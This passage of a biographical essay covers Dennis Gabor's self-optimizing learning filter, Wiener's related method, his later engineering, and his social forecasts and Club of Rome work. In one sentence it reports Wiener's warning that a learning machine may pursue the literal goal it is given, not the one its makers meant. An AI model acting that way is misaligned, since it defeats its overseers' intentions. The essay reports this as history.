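Here the x's are the inputs and the c's are the coefficients. Even a limit of 94 terms was severe. A full second-degree polynomial in 18 inputs has 190 terms (one constant, 18 linear terms and 171 products and squares), and a full third-degree polynomial has 1,330. The builders therefore had to choose the terms in advance, and the machine learned only their coefficients.

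Multiplication was the hard part to engineer. The machine contained 80 multipliers of a new design, each capable of more than 1,000 multiplications a second with an error of 0.5 per cent or less. In each multiplier, two currents flowed through two coils, which attracted each other with a force proportional to the product of the currents. A piezoelectric crystal, which produces a voltage when pressed, turned the force into an electrical signal. Questions about the design remained in 1960, when Gabor wrote to Wilby about the multiplier's behaviour at low frequencies, according to Imperial College Archives' *A list of the second series of the papers and correspondence* (1998).

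To train the machine, the operators gave it a recorded signal and a target record containing the output they wanted. A training device measured the mean-square difference between the machine's output and the target. After each run, the device changed one coefficient and ran the same record again, following a strategy that ensured the error fell from run to run.

The procedure works because the output contains products of the inputs but never products of the coefficients. Let g be one term, c its coefficient and r the error that would remain if c were zero. The mean-square error is then

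mean of (r − cg)² = mean(r²) − 2c·mean(rg) + c²·mean(g²)

which is a parabola in c, opening upwards, with a single lowest point. Three measurements are enough to locate it. Suppose the error is 5 when the coefficient is −1, 2 when it is 0 and 3 when it is 1. The parabola through these points is 2c² − c + 2, so the best setting is 0.25, where the error is 1.875.

The error forms a bowl when plotted against all 94 coefficients, with no low point other than the true minimum, so the machine could not get stuck at a poor setting. But it could be slow, because changing one coefficient alters the best values of the others. If two terms of equal strength have a correlation of 0.9, each round of adjustments leaves 81 per cent of the distance to the best setting, so reducing that distance tenfold takes eleven rounds. At 2 milliseconds per result, a record of 5,000 points takes 10 seconds to run, so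 one round of all 94 coefficients would take about 16 minutes even with only one run for each.

The machine could be trained as a filter, a predictor or a simulator, depending on the target its operators chose. To train a filter, they played a noisy record and used the clean signal as the target, so they needed a clean copy of a typical signal beforehand. To train a predictor, they played a signal and used its value a fixed time later as the target. This was the easiest to arrange, since any long record already contained the later values. To train a simulator, they fed the machine the input of an unknown mechanism and used the mechanism's output as the target. After training, they could read a formula for the mechanism from the coefficient settings.

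Engineers debated the machine in London on 6 December 1960 and again in Manchester. The Institution of Electrical Engineers printed the *Discussion on 'A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself'* (1961) directly after the paper. The paper described only a few initial test applications, so its claim of universality was based mainly on mathematics. A polynomial with enough terms can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, but 94 terms are often not enough. A polynomial can also quickly become inaccurate outside the range of the training record, since doubling an input multiplies a cubic term by eight. The record had to be long enough to be typical, and the process had to keep behaving as it had before.

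In the late 1980s, neural networks predicted a chaotic series with errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of polynomial methods like Gabor's. A neural network has adjustable coefficients inside its non-linear units as well as outside them, so it can form its own terms during training. The drawback is that its error, as a function of the coefficients, is no longer a simple bowl with one lowest point.

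### What Wiener took from Gabor

Wiener learned of the machine before the full paper appeared, from Gabor's inaugural lecture as professor in March 1959, which was mainly about how electronic inventions affect society. He discussed it in the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book on control and communication in animals and machines. In a new chapter on learning and self-reproducing machines, he credited the method partly to Gabor and partly to himself. Both men represented an unknown device by a set of known non-linear units that share one input, and found each unit's weight by least squares.

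Gabor trained his machine on records of the process it would have to handle, whereas Wiener fed the same random electrical noise to the unknown device, or "black box", and to his own adjustable "white box". The statistics of this noise are so well known that he could choose units whose outputs are uncorrelated. The best weight for one unit then does not depend on the others, so Wiener's method needs only a single round of adjustment. This is an advantage over Gabor's method, but Wiener's works only when the experimenter can put noise into the black box. That is impossible with the weather, for example, but Gabor's machine could be trained on past weather records.

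Wiener also needed a good multiplier. In the chapter he praised the one that Gabor's student had invented as "particularly effective and inexpensive", but in the preface he complained that the inaugural lecture did not give the multiplier's accuracy or the range of amplitudes it could handle. The 1961 paper gave the accuracy.

Wiener's own, larger claim in the chapter was that a white box that takes on a black box's function has in a sense been reproduced from it, and that this is philosophically close to a gene acting as a template for another gene. He did not claim that the details were the same. The comparison is loose because someone must first build the white box with all its units, and only the weights are copied. In the same chapter, Wiener warned that a learning machine may pursue the literal goal it has been given rather than the one its makers meant. He based this warning on game-playing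 machines that might one day help plan wars, not on Gabor's filter.

Gabor spoke about Wiener at a memorial meeting in Genoa in October 1965. In the talk, later printed as *Wiener and the art of communication* (1996), he said that Wiener had done engineering great service but always remained a pure mathematician. He considered Wiener's main achievement to be linking random phenomena with the arts of communication and control.

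### Television, plasmas and fusion

Gabor's other large engineering project at Imperial was a flat television tube. An ordinary tube is deep because the electron gun sits behind the screen and the beam needs room to spread across it. In Gabor's design, the beam travelled parallel to the screen behind a partition, then turned round the edge and bent forward onto the screen. The Imperial College Archives hold a 1956 lecture on the tube, a 1958 paper with P. R. Stuart and P. G. Kalman on black-and-white and colour versions, and a 1968 paper on a tube that steered the beam entirely with electric fields. The tube did not go into mass production, and later flat televisions used other technologies.

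He also returned to the gas discharges he had studied at Siemens. In a mercury arc at low pressure, the fastest electrons escape to the wall, and the others collide too rarely to replace them. The American physicist Irving Langmuir had nevertheless found the full range of speeds that frequent collisions would produce. In 1955 Gabor, Eric Ash and D. Dracott proposed an explanation for "Langmuir's paradox". Gabor wrote in his Nobel Foundation autobiography that the electrons exchange energy with an oscillating layer at the tube wall rather than with one another. Physicists were still proposing other explanations half a century later.

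Gabor worked for several years on an unsuccessful scheme for nuclear fusion. He hoped to form a hot plasma with a beam of ions carrying 1,000 amperes, so quickly that the plasma's instabilities would have no time to grow. His calculations showed that at least one instability always remained, and he later said he was glad that this had saved the cost of developing the scheme. The work had gone a little beyond calculation, though, since his 1960 correspondence includes a drawing of parts for an ion gun and an acknowledgement that he had received ceramic material from a manufacturer.

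After he retired in 1967, Gabor kept a research fellowship at Imperial and worked part-time for CBS Laboratories in Stamford, Connecticut. He and its president, Peter Goldmark, a friend from Berlin, worked together on new methods of communication and display.

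## Gabor as social forecaster, 1958–1978

Gabor dated his interest in the future of industrial civilisation to 1958, the year Imperial College made him a professor. That November he and his brother André published an article in French about using entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, to measure social and economic freedom (copy in the Imperial College Archives). He took the subject to a wider audience in his inaugural lecture of March 1959, which Archives Hub's *GABOR, Professor Dennis (1900-1979)* lists as "Electronic Inventions and their Impact on Civilization". The monthly *Encounter* printed an abridged version in May 1960 as *Inventing the Future* (Gabor, 1960).

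He then wrote a book with the same title, in what he called "a year of Saturdays", and published it in 1963. He followed it with *Innovations* (1970), which treats invention as a means of both liberation and destruction, and *The Mature Society* (1972). During the 1960s he also lectured to the British Council of Social Service, the Treasury and the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. By 1971 he ranked this work above his unfinished inventions.

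### Social inventions first

Gabor argued that technology had advanced faster than the institutions meant to govern it. He concluded that inventive people should work first on social inventions, by which he meant new institutions or practices designed to solve social problems.

He gave an example in his *Banquet speech* (Gabor, 1971) in Stockholm that December, calling the Nobel Foundation "a brilliant social invention" that crowned the life's work of Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. He felt some kinship with Nobel, a fellow inventor and introvert who "did not like people, but he loved humanity". Gabor told the guests that the wealth from applied science had not made anyone proud, happy or confident. He suspected that human nature was well suited to climbing out of the jungle but badly suited to living contentedly at the top. He said that science and art needed wise institutions to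 protect them from "the fighting animal in man", and he wanted the next generation to make such institutions its first priority.

Gabor wanted "a force of thinkers" to say what the institutions were for and to supply visions of society thirty or forty years ahead. He accused intellectuals who declined this work of a second *trahison des clercs*, or treason of the intellectuals. In an interview that Oltmans (1974) printed in *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra*, he said that he differed from other futurologists in being unashamedly normative, meaning that he thought a forecaster should give people of action a direction. He looked for allies in industry, where he had worked for 24 years and where he believed many of the most sensible and energetic people were.

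### Three threats

In *Inventing the Future*, Gabor warns of three dangers: nuclear war, overpopulation and the Age of Leisure, his name for a society in which machines leave most people with little necessary work. Joel Franklin, a professor of applied science, summarised the book's forecasts in a Caltech review of the American edition, also titled *Inventing the Future*.

Gabor was fairly calm about nuclear war. He expected the certainty of retaliation to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, and thought both were becoming too prosperous to care much about political doctrine. He worried more about population, which was growing fast because death rates had fallen, not because birth rates had risen. He therefore saw birth control as the only acceptable remedy, and expected the world's religions to drop their objections as crowding got worse.

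Leisure is the only one of these dangers that most people would call a benefit. Gabor reasoned that people need work to stay mentally healthy, and need to believe that the work matters. If a small minority could do all the useful work in an advanced country, everyone else would lose that belief along with their jobs. A programme listing on TheTVDB paraphrases him as saying that leisure, if it came too early, could threaten society as much as the atom bomb. The condition about timing implies that people could learn to live with leisure if they had time to prepare.

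Gabor told Oltmans that growth had kept industrial societies peaceful because it gave workers hope. A scientist can hope to gain knowledge and reputation throughout life, but a factory worker who starts at sixteen or eighteen often earns the same standard wage until he leaves, so his only hope is a larger share of a growing economy. When growth stops, he can gain only by taking from someone else. Gabor thought he could already see this in the three countries where he lived, the United States, England and Italy, where growth had slowed a little and class conflict had sharpened. He feared that the public would eventually ask for strong governments, which he regarded as another name for dictators, as he had watched happen in Germany.

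In 1963 Gabor proposed a change of values as the cure. He argued that an automated, crowded society could no longer treat rising production and saving lives as its highest aims, and that people would have to learn to value knowledge and beauty for their own sake. In Franklin's summary, Gabor wanted abundance and satisfaction for "the common man" and "a life of creative struggle for the uncommon man". He never stopped dividing people into these two kinds, and the division drew some of the sharpest criticism of his later work.

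### "Futures can be invented"

Gabor's best-known sentence, "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented," comes near the end of the 1963 book, in a passage about the limits of computers. According to the text that Javed quotes in *Invent the Future*, Gabor says that people are still masters of their fate, and that rational thinking cannot predict the future even with the help of "any conceivable electronic computors". It can only map the possibilities as they look today, and the map will be different tomorrow, once one of them has become real. Technical and social inventions keep widening the range of possibilities, for good or evil. Gabor adds that invention is rational but not logical, meaning that nobody can deduce an invention from what is already known.

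Gabor, who had recently built a learning machine, took a careful view of computing. His machine could predict a signal only while the process behind it stayed the same. A society that keeps inventing things does not meet this condition, however powerful the computer.

Gabor often returned to the subject. The Imperial College Archives list an after-dinner talk on the future of computers at a programming symposium in July 1962 and a lecture called "The Dangers of Automatism" at the University of California in February 1967. By the time he spoke to Oltmans, he had become more hopeful about what computers could do for planners. System dynamics, which simulates how the parts of a complicated system affect one another over time, now let scientists quantify what they had previously grasped only imperfectly and by intuition. He thought politicians might listen to the results if scientists first agreed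 among themselves and then had some early successes with social projects. Simmons (1971), in a management article also called *Inventing the Future*, instead concluded from the book that how people shape their world is a matter of free choice, and belongs more to humanists, poets and writers than to machines or scientists.

Quote Investigator (2012) found no earlier source for the sentence than the 1963 book. Other people soon reworded it, and Popik collected dated examples in *The best way to predict the future is to design it*. In March 1963 the science writer Nigel Calder, reviewing the book in *New Scientist*, paraphrased Gabor as saying that we cannot predict the future but can invent it. By 1966 an American television producer was crediting the original wording to "someone". The computer scientist Alan Kay published the modern version, "the best way to predict the future is to invent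 it", in 1983, and later recalled first saying it at a Xerox meeting in 1971. Others have since credited versions of it to George Pake, who founded the Xerox laboratory where Kay worked, and to the designer Buckminster Fuller, though Popik found no evidence that Fuller said it. TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* attributes Kay's wording to Gabor.

Kay presents invention as a way of predicting the future, while Gabor denies that prediction is possible and proposes invention instead. Don Norman, who writes about design, rejects both views in *You can’t predict the future by inventing it*. He argues that the most successful inventions change the world in ways nobody could foresee when they were new, so inventors cannot know what future they are making.

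The objection is decisive against Kay's version. Gabor had already conceded much of it when he wrote that each new invention changes the map. But Norman's point still weakens the programme of social invention, which depends on designing an institution for a chosen effect. Gabor's own career supports Norman, since he called holography, like his mercury lamp, an exercise in serendipity. A failed institution is also harder to set aside than a failed lamp, because people have to live with it until someone manages to change it.

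### The forecasts fifty years on

Gabor was writing about roughly the next fifty years, so 2013 is a fair date at which to check him.

The all-out nuclear war Gabor ruled out has not happened, in those fifty years or since. It is harder to say whether he was right about the reason, because the absence of a war does not show what prevented it. Franklin thought the book complacent on this point and called that its one serious fault. Retaliation deters only if the victim knows whom to hit, and Franklin asked what the United States would do if a submarine of unknown origin destroyed New York. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1963 and nine have them now, so Franklin was right to consider more than the two superpowers. However, no state has tried an anonymous nuclear attack, and any that did would risk having the weapon traced to it.

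Gabor later considered a third power, China. He told Oltmans that he put the chance of nuclear war between America and Russia before 2000 at zero, and that he had become more optimistic about China, which seemed to him to want neither a consumer society nor industrial superpower status. His conclusion held, but his argument for it failed, since China has become the world's largest manufacturer.

Gabor was largely right about population. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put world population growth at a little over 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s and a little under 1 per cent now. Over the same period, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to between two and three. If the population had kept growing at 2 per cent from its 1963 level of 3.2 billion, it would have reached nearly 11 billion by 2024 instead of about 8.2 billion. Birth control was the direct means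 of this slowdown, as Gabor expected. He was wrong about religion in at least one large case, since Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic ban on artificial contraception in 1968, although birth rates in Catholic countries still fell.

The forecast about work was wrong if it meant that most people would have nothing to do. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 55 per cent of Americans aged sixteen and over had a job in 1963, about 59 per cent in 2013 and about 60 per cent in 2024. The forecast was more accurate if it meant only that a small fraction of the workforce would make most of the goods. Manufacturing provided more than a quarter of American jobs outside farming in 1963 and less than a tenth in 2013. The rest of the workforce moved into services and office work. Gabor might have doubted that all of this work was useful, but the forecast's accuracy would then depend mainly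 on what counts as useful, which no official statistic can settle.

Gabor was wrong to expect, in the book, serious shortages of lead, zinc, copper, tin and petroleum within fifty years. According to the US Geological Survey, the world mined about four times as much copper in 2013 as in 1963, and oil production roughly tripled despite the price shocks of the 1970s. Forecasts of this kind tend to go wrong because reserves include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit. Copper reserves equalled 36 years of use at the current rate in 1972 and about 38 years in 2013, after four more decades of mining. But Gabor also called shortages the least of the world's worries, because he thought people solve technical problems more readily than any others, and that judgement has held up better than his forecast.

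### *The Mature Society*

By 1972 Gabor was using the term "mature society" for what he wanted industrial countries to become, a rich and peaceful society whose population and consumption had stopped growing. The difficulty was how to help people cope once they were secure. Kirkus Reviews (1972) quotes him as fearing that total security would "create unbearable boredom and bring out the worst in Irrational Man".

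Gabor's answer was to preserve effort and even hardship by separating work from production. Maddox (1972), in *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, reports Gabor's estimate that nearly 30 per cent of the labour force would otherwise be unemployed. Gabor proposed to find them other jobs, mostly in a much larger service sector. This would require extensive retraining, and he wanted many businessmen and officials to move into the schools. He thought lessons should be difficult because intellectual work was difficult and soft schooling bored bright pupils. His model was the nineteenth-century English public school, a fee-paying boarding school that trained character as well as intellect.

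He also wanted an "ethical quotient", or E.Q., alongside the intelligence quotient. According to Kirkus, he hoped that social engineering could weed out potential misfits, troublemakers and "power addicts". Maddox dismissed the quotient as "an Eysenckian nonsense", referring to Hans Eysenck, a psychologist who championed mental testing. Screening people who seek power is a defensible aim, but ambitious candidates whose careers depend on the test have every reason to give the answers the examiner wants, and someone has to decide which answers count as ethical.

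The idea is related to his sympathy for eugenics. *Gabor, Dennis* records that he shared many of the views of the British eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children, and that the writings of Julian Huxley and Charles Galton Darwin influenced him. Eugenics attracted him partly because he feared overpopulation. He told Oltmans that politicians were in a straitjacket because they had to please voters who were usually less intelligent than they were and sometimes had lower ethical standards. As evidence he cited British reforms on homosexuality, abortion and the death penalty, which a Labour government had passed against majority opinion. The reforms were liberal, but his explanation assumed that a better class of person had to make such decisions for everyone else.

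Kirkus called the book's vision "as elitist as it is improbable", and it is hard to defend Gabor against the charge of elitism. He told Oltmans that a no-growth society would have to curb the stock exchanges' freedom to cause slumps and the unions' freedom to hold a country to ransom, but must protect an entrepreneur's freedom to innovate and an author's freedom to write. His support for the last two freedoms is a better defence against a charge of authoritarianism than against one of elitism, because they mattered most to people like himself.

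Kirkus also complained that Gabor ignored poor countries. That is unfair to Gabor, who in 1963 had asked the richest countries to spend 2 per cent of their income on improving technology in the rest of the world, about six times the share that wealthy donor governments now give in official aid. It is less unfair to the book, because even Maddox, who read *The Mature Society* more sympathetically, found that Gabor acknowledged the duty to poor countries and then set it aside. Maddox saw that this weakened the central argument that people in rich countries need a challenge to stay sane, and he asked whether there could be a greater challenge than helping poor countries.

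Maddox also complained more broadly that the book was gloomy. Gabor described himself as an optimist, yet the book opened with rebellious students, absenteeism, drugs and violent crime. His best reply is in the Oltmans interview, where he called himself a preacher of hope and said that individuals could go on gaining knowledge and wisdom even if society as a whole stood still. Maddox's complaint still had some basis, because according to *Gabor, Dennis*, Gabor was privately a pessimist and secretly longed for the past. Maddox was right about the economics. He doubted that Americans had nearly all the goods they wanted and thought the age of leisure "as far round the corner as ever". Americans have gone on buying since then, even as output per head has more than doubled after inflation.

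### The Club of Rome and *Beyond the Age of Waste*

In 1968 Gabor became a founding member of the Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, officials and business people who studied global problems. The club closely resembled the force of thinkers he had asked for. It became famous in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, in which a team at MIT used a computer model to argue that population and consumption could not keep growing on a finite planet. According to the club's own history, some readers praised the report as prophetic while others called it alarmist (Club of Rome, 2026).

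Gabor defended *The Limits to Growth*, telling Oltmans that the book had been necessary and that economists had attacked it so fiercely because they knew no way to steer a free society except by constant growth. Maddox thought Gabor had fallen for "mindless computer modelling", whose results could be no better than its assumptions. Gabor could have replied that such a model shows what is possible and does not predict, and that he had wanted no more than this from computers in 1963. But by his own account inventions continually change what is possible, and the book's critics complained that its model had left out the effects of new technology.

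The club asked Gabor to help correct the omission. Early in 1973 its executive committee commissioned a small group of members, led by Gabor and the Italian chemist Umberto Colombo, to find out whether the planet's energy, materials and food could support a growing population, and where research would help most. Aurelio Peccei, the club's co-founder, wrote in his preface to *Beyond the Age of Waste* (Gabor, Colombo and colleagues, 1981), the second edition of their report, that the group's members were known in the club as the "technological optimists".

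In the summer of 1974 Gabor had a severe stroke. He could no longer read or write, and later lost almost all his speech, although his mind remained clear. The English edition of the report came out in 1978 with his name first on the title page. According to Peccei's preface, Gabor shaped the direction of the study and co-chaired the experts, Alexander King contributed ideas on science policy, and Colombo and Riccardo Galli pulled the material together and wrote the final text.

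Gabor therefore cannot have written the finished book, but he had about eighteen months to influence it before his stroke, and he cared about its subject. He had complained to Oltmans that people used copper and tin carelessly because they were cheap, and were burning in about a century oil that had taken hundreds of millions of years to form. He wanted nuclear power and synthetic oil ready before natural oil ran out, and called for a mobilisation of science to produce inventions that were not yet profitable but would become indispensable. In February 1974 he lectured in Zurich on the world's energy reserves. The Club of Rome's summary of *Beyond the Age of Waste* (1978) lists chapters on energy, materials, food, climate and the institutions of science, so at least the early chapters cover subjects he had already worked on.

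The authors' preface rejects zero growth as a target for the immediate future because the existing economic system could not cope with it. This position is milder than that of *The Mature Society*, but Gabor had never expected the change to be quick. He had told Oltmans that growth would have to end one day, that the transition would be extremely painful, and that free societies had no brakes.
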